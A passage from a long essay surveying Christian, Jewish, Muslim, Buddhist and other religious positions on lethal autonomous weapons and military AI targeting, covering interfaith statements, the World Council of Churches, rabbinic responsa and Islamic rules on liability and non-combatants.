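In February 2023, members of Stop Killer Robots met in Costa Rica to discuss digital dehumanisation, and some of them formed an interfaith group. The World Council of Churches' *WCC joins other organizations in interfaith statement* (2023) reports that the group published its statement that May, while the CCW's expert group was meeting in Geneva. In the text the World Council of Churches published, the endorsers asked for a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons that target people and those that "cannot be used with meaningful human control". They also asked for regulation to secure human control over "weapons with limited autonomy".

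The change of wording matters most for weapons that attack objects.

| Weapon | Wording of 2014 | Wording of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence system set to fire by itself at incoming missiles | Ban, read literally | Regulation |
| Munition that searches one square kilometre for two hours and attacks tanks of one model | Ban | Regulation, if the limits on area and time amount to meaningful control |
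| Sentry gun that fires by itself at anyone who crosses a line | Ban | Ban, because it targets people |
| Drone that rewrites its own target profile in flight | Ban | Ban, because its user cannot control what it will attack |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Not covered | Not covered |

The 2014 signatories probably did not mean to ban air defences. They wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist", although ships and missile batteries that could fire by themselves had been in service for decades. The 2023 wording removes that confusion. It also makes the demand easier for governments to accept, because a state can keep its missile defences and still support the treaty.

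By 2023 a pre-emptive ban also made less sense, and the demand omits the word "pre-emptive". The endorsers wrote that increasingly autonomous weapons were already killing people. The religious coalition followed diplomats and lawyers on the form of the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross had recommended much the same division in 2021, and the endorsers welcomed the states and international organisations that wanted specific prohibitions on systems that target humans.

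The new formula does not fully fit the coalition's moral argument. The endorsers objected to "delegating decisions about the life or death of people" to machines, but a tank-hunting munition kills a tank's crew without anyone having decided to attack that tank. If delegation is wrong in itself, it is hard to see why a weapon that detects tanks is acceptable when one that detects people is not. The endorsers could reply that a commander who confines the munition to a small area, where only enemy armour is present, has in effect made the decision. That reply depends on how tight the limits are, and the statement sets no standard for them. The Vatican's note of January 2025 is stricter because its definition also covers tank-hunting munitions.

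Fifteen organisations endorsed the 2023 statement, six of them from New Zealand. They include the New Zealand and Hungarian branches of Stop Killer Robots, so Pax Christi International's *"Protect Us All" from this Threat to Humanity* (2023) is not quite right to describe all fifteen as Christian, Buddhist or Muslim. Pax Christi International also reports that about 90 states then favoured legally binding rules, and that Russia "once again took the lead" in blocking progress in the expert group.

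On 27 August 2024 the World Council of Churches hosted a panel at the UN in Geneva, alongside another session of the expert group. The council reported 40 attendees and listed Christian, Muslim, Bahá'í and Soka Gakkai speakers. The panel produced no new text. Raza Shah Khan, who runs a peace organisation in Pakistan, argued that autonomous weapons cannot understand the value of life and asked states to work towards a binding treaty. Hayley Ramsay-Jones of Soka Gakkai International said that biased data would make the weapons most dangerous to marginalised groups. Illés Katona, a young Hungarian campaigner, made the less familiar argument that people at war still have a kind of conscience that inclines them towards peace, so wars left to machines would lead only to more wars.

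Kolade Fadahunsi, a Methodist minister from Nigeria, objected to autonomous weapons by citing the commandment against killing and asking who would "carry this sin" if a machine killed with no human in control. He had partly answered the question a moment earlier, when he said that those who voluntarily cooperate in murder also sin gravely. On that view, the people who build and launch the machine carry the sin.

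Fadahunsi's repeated involvement also shows how few people keep this debate going. He signed the 2014 declaration, directs the institute in Ibadan that endorsed the 2023 statement, and belongs to the World Council's commission on international affairs. Shah Khan's organisation and Soka Gakkai International had also endorsed the 2023 statement. Of the traditions on the panel, only the Bahá'í faith, represented by Simin Fahandej, had not endorsed it.

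### The World Council of Churches since 2019

The World Council of Churches joined Stop Killer Robots in 2019. In November of that year its executive committee adopted a minute asking member churches to press their governments to support an international ban on autonomous weapons. Sight Magazine's *World Council of Churches calls for an end to statelessness* quotes the committee calling the weapons "fundamentally objectionable and unconscionable". In 2021 the Council published a campaign guide for churches. In November 2022 a newly elected executive committee repeated the call for a pre-emptive ban on developing fully autonomous weapons, according to the Council's *WCC statement urges that technologies are placed at the service of people* (2022).

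Six months later the World Council of Churches (WCC) endorsed the two-part demand, but its leaders have not dropped the older one. In the *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026), Jerry Pillay, a South African Presbyterian who heads the WCC's staff, again spoke of a "global pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons". He called the campaign for it the most concrete expression of Pope Leo's appeal to disarm AI. The two demands could be consistent if "fully autonomous" means only weapons beyond meaningful control, but nobody at the WCC seems to have said that it does.

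Pillay said human control requires that people be able to interrupt a system at any stage, that its operators fully understand what it can do and where it fails, and that human beings remain accountable. A munition that its user cannot recall after launch would not meet the first condition, even if the user had confined it to a small area. Pillay said manufacturers, programmers, commanders, operators and governments might bear responsibility, and he called for laws to assign it, but he did not propose how to divide it among them.

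In June 2026 the Council signed Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which goes well beyond autonomous weapons. The signatories want states to stop using AI tools in military targeting and companies to stop supplying them for the "kill chain", the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. These tools include decision-support systems, including large language models that suggest or rank targets. The signatories reject the premise that a "human in the loop" can solve the problem at present. They argue that when software produces targets fast enough, human reviewers approve them without real scrutiny, and that real control over these systems isn't possible "in their current form".

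Leo's encyclical, published three weeks earlier, is more permissive on this point. The officer who studies 20 suggested targets in a shift could meet its criteria, but the signatories of the joint statement would still want her army to switch the software off. Their case is strongest for targeting on the scale they describe, such as the nearly 2,000 targets that Israel and the United States reportedly struck in Iran within 48 hours. It is weaker for the officer, because they object mainly to speed and volume. They would answer that the data behind the suggestions is often unreliable, that the software is opaque, and that armies buy such systems to go faster.

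In the World Council of Churches' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* (2026), Peter Prove, who directs the Council's commission on international affairs, said the Council signed because of its long campaign for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. He spoke of weapons that operate without meaningful human control, but most of the joint statement is about software that recommends targets to people. His explanation therefore does not show how thoroughly the Council has considered a halt to all AI targeting, which its governing bodies did not include when they called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

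Published counts of the signatories differ. Palombaro (2026), in *Joint declaration signed in Geneva against use of AI in warfare*, gave 226. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* (2026) notes that the coalition published the statement on 15 June and updated it on 23 June, and the list now has 137 organisations and 165 individuals. The coalition consists mainly of human rights and digital rights groups, and many of the individuals are technology workers. Besides the World Council, the religious signatories include Soka Gakkai International and Pax Christi Ireland. The statement describes Israel's attacks on Gaza as genocidal, and some of the Council's 356 member churches, which together have more than 580 million members, would surely dispute parts of the text.

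### Evangelicals and the Rome statement

American evangelicals have taken a more permissive position. In April 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, presented a statement of principles on artificial intelligence in Washington. The ERLC reported more than 60 signatories, including pastors, seminary professors and the Convention's then-president, J.D. Greear. *The Work of Our Hands*, the ERLC's 2025 guide for churches, includes the full text.

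In Article 10, on war, the signatories wanted love of neighbour and just war principles to govern military AI, which they thought might save lives and better protect non-combatants. They did not ask for a ban on any weapon. Their main condition is "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI carries out or does much to make possible. This covers decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, whereas the demand the interfaith coalition settled on four years later left out decision-support systems. But the condition is mild, because an operator who watches an autonomous weapon and can stop it provides oversight, and "review" might even mean an inquiry after the attack.

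The evangelical signatories also denied that "human agency or moral culpability in war can be delegated to AI". The word "can" makes this read as a claim that such delegation is impossible. Whoever deploys the system bears full moral responsibility for what it does, even if nobody could have foreseen it. The interfaith signatories of 2014 feared that nobody would be accountable and concluded that states must ban the weapons. The evangelicals hold that somebody is always accountable, so that reason for a ban does not apply. An army could accept Article 10 and still field an autonomous weapon, provided that someone supervised it and took responsibility for the results.

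The Southern Baptist Convention does not appear to have adopted a text on AI weapons. In its 2023 resolution on artificial intelligence, it asks leaders to use such technology with the utmost care but does not mention war. None of the 11 resolutions listed in Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) concerns military AI. Resolutions are not binding. A former head of the ERLC explains in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that they indicate where the delegates agree and leave individual consciences free. Individual Southern Baptists have gone further than Article 10. Andrew Walker, who teaches ethics at the denomination's seminary in Louisville, argued in *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* that AI must never have "full autonomy over the decision to kill".

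Several evangelical leaders joined Catholics and Jews at a summit in Rome in October 2025. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed the joint statement, as did Rabbi David Bashevkin and Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute in Jerusalem. The American Security Foundation organised the summit and the statement, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025). Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) reports about 40 participants and dates the signing to 22 October. The National Association of Evangelicals calls the document the "Rome Call for AI Ethics", but that is the name of a text the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020.

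Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes the signatories as wanting AI to remain "secure, safe, ethical, and under human control". They set out five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. None of these is specific to war. "Human control" here has a wider sense than in the weapons debate, since the signatories also said that nobody should develop superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public. Participants at the summit talked a good deal about chatbots that harm children or misrepresent religion. Kristine Torjesen of BioLogos, a Christian organisation concerned with science, called for an international ban on using AI "to autonomously wage war" in a separate article of her own. The 20 religious leaders who wrote to the US Congress in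 April 2026 addressed weapons directly, saying that the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine" (Axios, 2026).

### Anglicans and Orthodox

The Church of England's General Synod does not appear to have passed a motion on autonomous weapons. It debated AI in February 2024, but the motion it approved affirmed the dignity of work (Church of England, 2024). That April, Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, endorsed the Rome Call, a text about AI in general (Light of Truth, *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome call for AI ethics*).

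The fullest Anglican treatment comes from Helen-Ann Hartley, the Bishop of Newcastle, in a House of Lords speech on 19 April 2024. The Lords were debating *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems by a committee that had included a former Bishop of Coventry. The committee recommended human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's deployment and a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, according to the Church Times (2024). Hartley stressed that the report's title includes the word "proceed". She said that AI opens military possibilities that "cannot be refused", and that autonomous weapons designed according to sound military values could, at best, strengthen just war principles by reducing harm to civilians (reprinted in Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Newcastle emphasises importance of caution and public endorsement*, 2024).

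She also warned that armies might shift the moral burden onto a system with "no moral capacity and too much opacity". She cited a database that had identified 37,000 potential targets, and an intelligence officer who said that the machine's coldness had made the work easier. She concluded that people must attach human responsibility to each action. This is stricter than the evangelical demand, because a general decision to deploy a weapon would hardly meet it. Still, she did not ask for a ban. The Church of England belongs to the World Council of Churches, whose executive committee had asked members in 2019 to lobby for one. Her speech is therefore a fair example of how loosely the Council's appeals bind its members, though a bishop in the Lords speaks for herself, and another might have taken a different position.

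Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew of Constantinople, who ranks first in honour among Orthodox bishops but does not govern the other Orthodox churches, has spoken often about AI but does not seem to have issued a text on weapons. In Athens in May 2025 he warned of an "impending robotocracy" (Gatopoulos and Giannakouris, 2025). The journalists mentioned autonomous weapons as background, but his warning was about technology and automation in general. Elsewhere he has asked institutions to provide an ethical and legal framework for AI so that it does not marginalise the human person, according to *Technology and AI* by the Archons of the Ecumenical Patriarchate, a lay order that supports him. The Archons (2026) trace his concern with AI back to a conference in December 2024.

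It is unclear whether the Moscow Patriarchate has an official position on autonomous weapons. One of its representatives, Vakhtang Kipshidze, signed the 2014 interfaith declaration, evidently as the Russian member of the World Council's commission on international affairs. The declaration called for a ban, which the Russian government has repeatedly helped to block in Geneva. Kipshidze's signature did not commit the Patriarchate to supporting one.

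## What have Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and other authorities said?

The most direct ruling on autonomous weapons from outside Christianity is Jewish. In June 2019 the law committee of Judaism's Conservative movement voted 18 to 0 for a responsum (a written legal opinion) by Rabbi Daniel Nevins, then a dean at the Jewish Theological Seminary in New York. The responsum, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019), concluded under halakhah, or Jewish religious law, that these weapons must not use lethal force on people unless a human directs it. Official rulings are scarce elsewhere. Orthodox rabbis have written essays, an international council of Muslim jurists has ruled on AI without mentioning weapons, and Buddhist, Hindu and Sikh views come mostly from organisations or from old texts that readers must themselves apply to new machines.

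### Who answers for a machine in Jewish law

Nevins began with the law of agency, since a machine that acts on someone's behalf looks like an agent. The Talmud's basic rule is that a person's agent is like the person, so if a man sends a friend to buy a lamb, the man has bought it. The rule has an exception for wrongdoing. If Reuben sends Simon to steal an ox, Simon is the thief, because he should have obeyed God rather than Reuben. Reuben has also sinned by leading Simon astray, but only Simon has to pay.

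The rabbis also discussed agents that cannot disobey. In Talmudic law, a courtyard can acquire ownerless property that lands in it on its owner's behalf, so they had to consider a courtyard that "acquires" someone else's property. One rabbi, Ravina, said that liability passes to an agent only if the law binds that agent. Another, Rav Sama, said that it passes only if the agent could have refused. A courtyard meets neither condition, so its owner is liable. Under a similar rule in an early commentary on Exodus, a man whose sheep graze in a neighbour's field is liable if he handed them to a small child, but not if he handed them to a competent adult.

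Nevins placed today's machines in the same category as the courtyard, because no commandment binds them and they cannot refuse an order that falls within their programming. Liability therefore stays with the person who set them to work. If an officer orders a soldier to shoot a prisoner, the soldier answers for the killing and the officer shares the moral blame. If the officer gives the same task to a drone, the officer alone bears the blame. On this reasoning, a person who orders a killing has more responsibility when a machine carries it out than when a soldier does. The Holy See's mission had reached a similar conclusion in 2015.

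Rabbinic law also lets unqualified carriers perform the middle of an act. For example, a husband may send a bill of divorce by post, as long as a qualified person starts the process and another completes it. Medieval jurists called the carrier's part "the act of a monkey", after a Talmudic case in which a monkey or an elephant delivers food. Nevins applied this rule only to ritual, but it suggests a way to distinguish guided weapons from autonomous ones. A guided missile carries out the middle of an attack that a person has aimed at a particular truck. An autonomous weapon also performs the last step, choosing what to strike, so no qualified person completes the attack.

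The law of damages is more lenient towards the user, because liability shrinks as more independent causes come between a person's act and the harm.

| What a person does | Who is liable in rabbinic law | A military parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots an arrow | The archer, fully, even after the arrow has left the bow | A missile fired at a chosen truck |
| Ties up a victim in the path of water and releases it | The person, for murder | A weapon released over a street full of people |
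| Causes a flood that later reaches someone | Arguably not liable for murder, because the water acted as a "second force" | A drone that searches for hours and then picks a target |
| Lights a safe fire that a freak wind spreads | The person, but not fully | A drone that hits a bus through a fault nobody could foresee |

The parallels in the right-hand column are only illustrations, but Israeli rabbis have already applied this body of law to cars. Nevins discusses a 2018 article in which Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka used a distinction drawn by the medieval commentator Nahmanides. An ox under a yoke is like a tool in a craftsman's hand, while a pack donkey walks of its own accord. They argued that a self-driving car resembles the donkey, so its passengers should not have to pay for accidents they could not have anticipated.

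That rule is reasonable for passengers but would be perverse for armies, because a commander could reduce his liability by buying a more independent weapon. Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein, a leading Orthodox scholar in Israel who died in 2015, warned more generally that a clever thief could commit a perfect crime through a sufficiently indirect mechanism, and he urged the leading authorities to close the loophole. Nevins agreed that rabbis might be lenient about indirect action in ritual matters, such as Sabbath labour, but should be stricter where other people get hurt.

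He did not settle which person is liable. He listed the designer, the manufacturer, the vendor and the user, and said that responsibility should rest with whoever is most responsible for the particular action, perhaps jointly with others. In a later lecture he suggested looking at the machine's record, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *What can rabbis say in an age of driverless cars*. The Talmudic rabbis made the owner of an ox pay more if the ox had gored before. By the same logic, if a targeting system has mistaken a school bus for a troop carrier, an army that uses it again would have a weaker excuse for the next mistake.

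### What the Conservative ruling forbids

Nevins took the case for autonomous weapons seriously. He noted that soldiers are tired, frightened and angry, that their moral record in war is unimpressive, and that using a machine that behaved more consistently might be not only permissible but obligatory. He rejected this case partly for practical reasons. Without a human decision there would be an "accountability gap", he wrote, and commanders might use weapons for whose results they would never personally answer. This seems to conflict with his earlier finding that liability remains with the person. The two claims are compatible if he meant that people ought to answer for the results but in practice would not.

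Nevins's other reason comes from the Jewish law of self-defence. The Talmud permits killing a "pursuer", someone who is coming to kill, and even tells the defender to strike first. But a defender who kills when a lesser injury would have stopped the attacker is liable for the death. Nevins pointed to David, who spared Saul when he could have killed him. A defender therefore has to judge whether the person is really attacking and whether anything short of killing would stop the attack. He held that nobody may give a machine the authority to make that judgement about human targets.

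The ruling treats weapons that attack objects differently from those that attack people. Nevins accepted autonomous defences against missiles and malware, but wanted human operators on duty around the clock to authorise lethal attacks. The objects he named, such as mines, missiles and sensors, have nobody inside. He did not discuss munitions that target tanks, but tanks have crews, and a ban on attacking humans "without human direction" would mean little if it did not cover people inside armoured vehicles. On that reading, his position is closer to the Vatican's 2025 definition than to the 2023 interfaith formula.

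Nevins's final ruling requires people to "authorize lethal actions" in transport, medicine and war alike. In the responsum's section on cars, however, he wrote that a person should be consulted in any life-or-death situation unless the delay would itself endanger life. He also wrote that a self-driving car in a crash should try to avoid danger to everyone, then sacrifice property, and only then put its own passengers first. These crash rules are hard to reconcile with the final ruling. An army officer under rocket fire could argue that the delay endangers lives there too, but Nevins did not extend the exception to weapons, and his ruling leaves little room for that argument.

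Nevins looked for precedents on whether a sufficiently advanced machine could become responsible for itself in the legends of the golem, an artificial man made by mystical means. Around 1700 Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem could count towards the ten people needed for communal prayer, and decided that it could not. His son Jacob Emden compared the creature to an animal in human form. Nevins reasoned that machines may compute and even speak, but "they cannot feel responsible, fear failure, or love". He wrote this before the spread of large language models, and admitted in New Jersey Jewish News' *Thinking about AI* that their abilities surprised him. The golem lacked fluent speech, so that part of the comparison no longer fits. His argument from guilt and obligation still holds unless someone shows that machines have these too.

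In the lecture Nevins also explained how armies come to give up control. Each side learned to jam the other's drones, so engineers gave the drones their own maps and targeting information and let them attack without an operator. He imagined a drone sent to destroy a troop carrier in an empty field, but the carrier has since driven into a town and is surrounded by children. He said a person needs to be involved when a life is at stake, because people feel responsible and can be held responsible.

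### Orthodox and Israeli opinions

Orthodox Judaism seems to have no comparable ruling, and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel does not appear to have issued one, even though Israel makes much of the relevant technology. Berman (2020) observed in *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Israelis hardly discussed the difficulties these weapons raise. The literature consists of essays and academic articles. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi, has written about autonomous weapons on the battlefield and in policing. He was a founding engineer of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, according to JTA's *Mois Navon*.

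The Orthodox rabbi Shlomo Brody has made the most developed argument against the weapons. *Jewish Ethics in the Age of Autonomous Warfare* (Brody, 2023) starts with an Israeli decision in September 2003. The leaders of Hamas had gathered in a three-storey building in Gaza. A bomb big enough to flatten it would have killed them all, along with many civilians. Avi Dichter, who headed the Shin Bet security service, thought the strike was proportionate. The chief of staff, Moshe Yaalon, did not, and Prime Minister Ariel Sharon called it off. The air force instead fired a smaller missile at the top floor, but the meeting was on the ground floor and the men escaped.

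Brody thinks either man could have been right. He lists nine values in Jewish writing on war, among them human dignity, the wrongness of bloodshed, courage, national honour and a special duty to protect one's own people. No fixed ranking settles every conflict among them, so someone has to weigh them in each case and defend the result. He concludes that no algorithm can reliably find the right answer in every situation.

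Brody objects that a machine cannot provide a "moral accounting", in which the person who killed explains why one value outweighed another and learns from it. He would object even if the machine's results were as good as a human's. He considers legal liability a solvable problem, and writes in Sapir that people could, for instance, agree that the last human to make a decision bears responsibility. He accepts self-driving cars, because a driver in a sudden emergency hardly deliberates anyway, and he welcomes AI that identifies targets or estimates civilian casualties. But his reasoning about drivers also applies to some decisions in war. A gunner with two seconds to stop an incoming aircraft deliberates no more than the driver does, so Brody's objection is strongest for planned strikes like the one in Gaza.

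Berman, who teaches Jewish thought and once commanded a tank, relies more on biblical texts. Genesis 9:6 says that anyone who sheds human blood shall have his own blood shed "by man", which Berman takes to mean that even justified killing needs a human agent. He adds that Jewish law requires a human to slaughter animals, even though some European states prefer automation, and that the Bible links killing in battle with risking one's own life. The verse gives his reading some support, but it can also be read as simply authorising human courts to punish murderers. His point about risk would also count against artillery and piloted drones.

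Berman exempts static defensive weapons, including landmines and anti-aircraft missiles, and says that self-defence may even require them. Nevins would probably disagree about mines, since they kill people without anyone's consent at the time. Berman also thinks that Jewish law should take account of international law and other nations' decisions on autonomous weapons, so a treaty would carry some religious weight. He notes that some Israeli rabbis deny that universal ethics may constrain national security at all.

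The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham rejects most of these worries. In *And you shall be like God, knowing good and evil*, he argues that people fear losing control to something non-human and then look for reasons to justify the fear. He says that human soldiers also misidentify targets, that states already have different values, that modern missiles already make decisions in flight, and that nuclear weapons are far more destructive. He also says that "playing God" is not a category of Jewish law. He allows for regulation, but he expects a ban would bind only law-abiding democracies while dictators and terrorists kept building.

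Abraham asks about a machine that does better than people, whereas Brody considers one that does only as well. Abraham's case is harder for Brody, because some civilians would then die so that a commander could do the moral accounting himself. Yet Abraham does not think that automation excuses anyone. His son proposed a system that would publish a list of buildings in Gaza and, after each rocket attack, warn the residents of the next building and then bomb it automatically. According to the summary on Abraham's website, he was inclined to support the idea but held that those who built and operated the system would remain responsible. Destroying one family's house for a rocket that somebody else fired is objectionable whether or not a person presses the button, and an argument about automation can miss that objection.

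Lay opinion has followed Brody more than Abraham. Steven Mandel represents FJMC International, an organisation of Jewish laymen, at the United Nations. His article, which is not a ruling, urges Jewish men to care about the issue and uses almost exactly Brody's line that autonomous weapons are "not so much immoral as amoral".

Rabbis disagree about whether software could give religious rulings. Brand's *Can Artificial Intelligence Pasken?* ("pasken" is Yiddish for giving a ruling) summarises 2023 interviews in which four Orthodox rabbis, including Hershel Schachter, were sceptical, partly because a machine lacks human judgement and experience. In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)*, Abraham sees no objection in principle to relying on software once it is expert enough, except where Jewish law requires a body with formal authority, such as the Sanhedrin, the ancient high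 court.

### What Muslim jurists have ruled

The main collective ruling on AI by Muslim jurists is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Academy is the legal council of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of 57 states, and "fiqh" means Islamic jurisprudence. Its jurists met in Doha in May 2025 and ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default, subject to six conditions. The purpose and outcomes must be lawful; the system must bring benefit and prevent harm; it must not insult religions; it must protect information, rights and freedoms; it must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation; and its users must be honest and transparent.

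The Academy did not mention weapons, and none of its six conditions requires human control. A defence ministry could argue that defending the country is a lawful purpose and a benefit. A critic could answer that outcomes must also be lawful, so a weapon that kills civilians fails. The condition about security could support either side, because every weapon threatens somebody's security and armies exist to protect the nation's. Because permission is the default, the critic must show that a condition has been broken. By contrast, Pope Leo's rule forbids anyone to delegate lethal force, however good the purpose.

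The jurists also recommended a study of whether AI could have legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and be sued, though the Academy has so far gone no further than asking for the study. Nevins gave AI's lack of that status as a reason to keep people liable. If a state granted it to a weapon or a scoring system, a victim might end up with a claim against software that owns nothing.

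The documents the jurists considered included the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), from ICESCO, an intergovernmental body for education, science and culture, and SDAIA, the Saudi government's data and AI authority. Although the published charter is dated 2026, 53 countries had approved it in March 2025. Its supporters present it as a remedy for international charters that do not fully reflect Islamic values. It shows considerable agreement among governments, but governments do not issue fatwas, so a Muslim who disagrees with the charter is not departing from a religious ruling.

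Muslim authorities appear to have said little about autonomous weapons specifically. Neither Al-Azhar, the Cairo institution with the widest influence among Sunni scholars, nor the senior Shia jurists of Najaf and Qom seem to have issued a fatwa on them. There is a Shia precedent for ruling on a whole class of weapons. In 2010 Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden, though analysts dispute whether this was a formal fatwa and how far it bound the state.

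### Liability, trust and non-combatants in Islamic law

Islamic law has principles that could support a ruling. Religious duties fall on a *mukallaf*, a sane adult who can understand and obey a command. A well-known saying of the Prophet Muhammad exempts the sleeper, the child and the insane. A machine has no understanding of God's commands, so it would hardly qualify as a *mukallaf*, and someone else must answer for what it does.

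Under Islamic rules on damage, a person who causes harm directly is liable even without intent, while a person who creates the conditions for it is liable only if he did something wrongful. The Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, which drew on the Hanafi school of law, gives an example. If one man digs a pit in a public road and another throws an animal into it, the thrower pays. If the animal falls in by itself, the digger pays, because he had no right to dig there. If a commander's drone is merely his instrument, he killed directly. If it is more like an animal that wanders off, he is liable only if he was at fault, for example by releasing it near a market. Another saying of the Prophet holds that there is no compensation for injuries by a dumb beast, although jurists made riders and herders pay when they were in control or careless. Jewish law raises much the same difficulty with the ox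 and the donkey.

Muslim writers on technology also often appeal to trusteeship. The Qur'an calls human beings God's *khalifa*, or deputy, on earth (2:30), and says that the heavens, the earth and the mountains refused a "trust" that human beings then accepted (33:72). A trustee may use tools and helpers but must account for what was entrusted to him, which supports the view that responsibility stays with humans. Trusteeship does not by itself forbid any particular weapon, since a careful trustee might choose the most precise tool available.

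Islam has specific rules on whom soldiers may kill. The Qur'an permits fighting those who fight and forbids transgression (2:190). The Prophet forbade killing women and children. Abu Bakr, the first caliph, is said to have also told his army to spare old people and monks in their cells, and not to cut down fruit trees. A weapon that recognised uniforms and rifles might apply some of these rules better than a frightened conscript.

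In one story, Usama ibn Zayd, a companion of the Prophet, killed an enemy in battle who had just recited the Muslim profession of faith. Usama explained that the man had said it only out of fear of the sword. The Prophet rebuked him, asking whether he had torn open the man's heart to see. The Qur'an likewise tells fighters to make sure before they treat someone who greets them peacefully as an enemy (4:94). A fighter has to accept a sign of peace even when he suspects a trick. A target profile describes what an enemy looks like, and a man who is surrendering may still match it until he speaks.

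Defenders of the weapons can also cite Islamic texts. Classical jurists allowed armies to use catapults against fortified towns, citing reports that the Prophet had used one at Ta'if, even though the stones could hit people it was forbidden to target. They debated at length when necessity justified this. A jurist today could treat an autonomous weapon as a better catapult. Whether it was permitted would then depend on how many innocent people it killed and what alternatives the army had. The story of Usama supports a requirement that someone look before striking, but no major council has yet drawn that conclusion about autonomous weapons.

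### May a machine judge or issue a fatwa?

Muslim institutions have paid more attention to AI in their own work. In August 2025, an international body of fatwa offices affiliated with Egypt's state fatwa authority, Dar al-Ifta, held a conference in Cairo with a track on AI in institutional fatwa work. *The Reality of Fatwa in the United States* (Abouseif, 2025) was one of the conference papers.

Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* concludes that AI may help a mufti, the scholar who issues fatwas, with research but may never take over the mufti's authority. This is a university article and binds nobody, but its conclusion fits the classical conditions that a mufti be learned, upright and aware of the questioner's circumstances. If a woman asks whether she may break her fast because of an illness, for example, software can collect what jurists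 have written on the subject, but the mufti must also find out how ill she is and is answerable to God for misleading her.

The case against a machine judge is stronger, because a judge's verdict binds people who never asked for it. Classical jurists required the judge to be a sane adult of good character. According to a famous saying, a judge who reasons honestly earns one reward for a wrong verdict and two for a right one. According to another, two judges out of three will go to hell. Both sayings make sense only if the judge has a conscience and something to lose. The Academy's 2025 resolution does not cover judges or fatwas, so on this subject too there is a scholarly argument but no general ruling.

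### Intention in Buddhist ethics

In Buddhism the moral weight of killing depends on intention. In an early discourse, the Buddha defines karma, the action whose results return to the person who did it, as intention. Commentators in the Theravada school, the older tradition now strongest in Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia, divided killing into five elements: there is a living being, the killer knows it is alive, the killer intends to kill it, the killer makes an effort to do so, and the being dies as a result. A man who steps on an unseen insect has not broken the precept against killing, because the second and third elements are missing.

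A weapon without a mind cannot meet these conditions, so it generates no karma, and all of the karma belongs to people. The commentators also considered killing at a distance. The effort to kill can be a blow with one's own hand, an order, a missile, or a fixed device such as a trap. The monastic code discusses a monk who digs a pit with the thought that whoever falls in will die. If a human being falls in and dies, the monk has committed one of the four offences for which a monk is expelled from the order, even though he had no particular victim in mind.

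This is about as close as an ancient text comes to describing an autonomous weapon. A commander who releases a weapon to kill whoever fits a profile has dug that kind of pit, and he cannot defend himself by saying he did not choose the victim. The analysis is less helpful when the weapon kills someone by mistake. If the commander believed that only soldiers were in the area, he did not intend the death of a farmer who drove through it. A Buddhist could criticise him for carelessness, but that is a lesser fault than killing, and a ban based on intention alone would not protect the farmer very well.

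Mahayana Buddhism, the dominant branch in East Asia and Tibet, has texts that allow killing in extreme cases. In one, a ship's captain who will later become the Buddha learns that a robber plans to murder the 500 merchants on board. He kills the robber to save the merchants and to spare the robber many ages in hell for murdering them, and he is ready to go to hell himself for the killing. Only his compassion and his willingness to suffer excuse the act. A machine might also calculate that one death is better than 500, but it could not act out of compassion or risk going to hell.

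Among Buddhist organisations, Soka Gakkai International has been the most active on weapons. Its disarmament work goes back to 1957, when Josei Toda, second president of the Japanese movement Soka Gakkai, condemned nuclear weapons before young members in Yokohama and called their use an absolute evil. His successor, Daisaku Ikeda, sent the United Nations a peace proposal nearly every year for four decades, and in 2019 he asked for a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The movement follows Nichiren, a thirteenth-century Japanese teacher, and its campaign draws more on the dignity of life and the suffering of Hiroshima and Nagasaki than on the rules about pits and traps.

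The Dalai Lama, the best-known Tibetan Buddhist teacher, has long called for military disarmament and for people to overcome their anger, but he does not seem to have taken a position on autonomous weapons. In conversations with scientists published in 1992, he would not rule out that a computer could one day become the physical basis for a stream of consciousness. If that happened, the machine could form intentions and acquire karma of its own. The Buddhist reason for placing all responsibility on people could therefore stop applying, unlike the Catholic one, because the Vatican's 2025 note treats moral responsibility as belonging to human persons by nature.

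### Hindu, Sikh and Bahá'í positions

No leading Hindu organisation seems to have issued a detailed position on autonomous weapons, but Hindu texts contain rules of war. The *Laws of Manu* forbids barbed, poisoned or concealed weapons and attacks on anyone who is asleep, disarmed, fleeing or surrendering with folded hands. In the epic *Mahabharata*, the armies agree on similar limits before the battle and then break them one after another.

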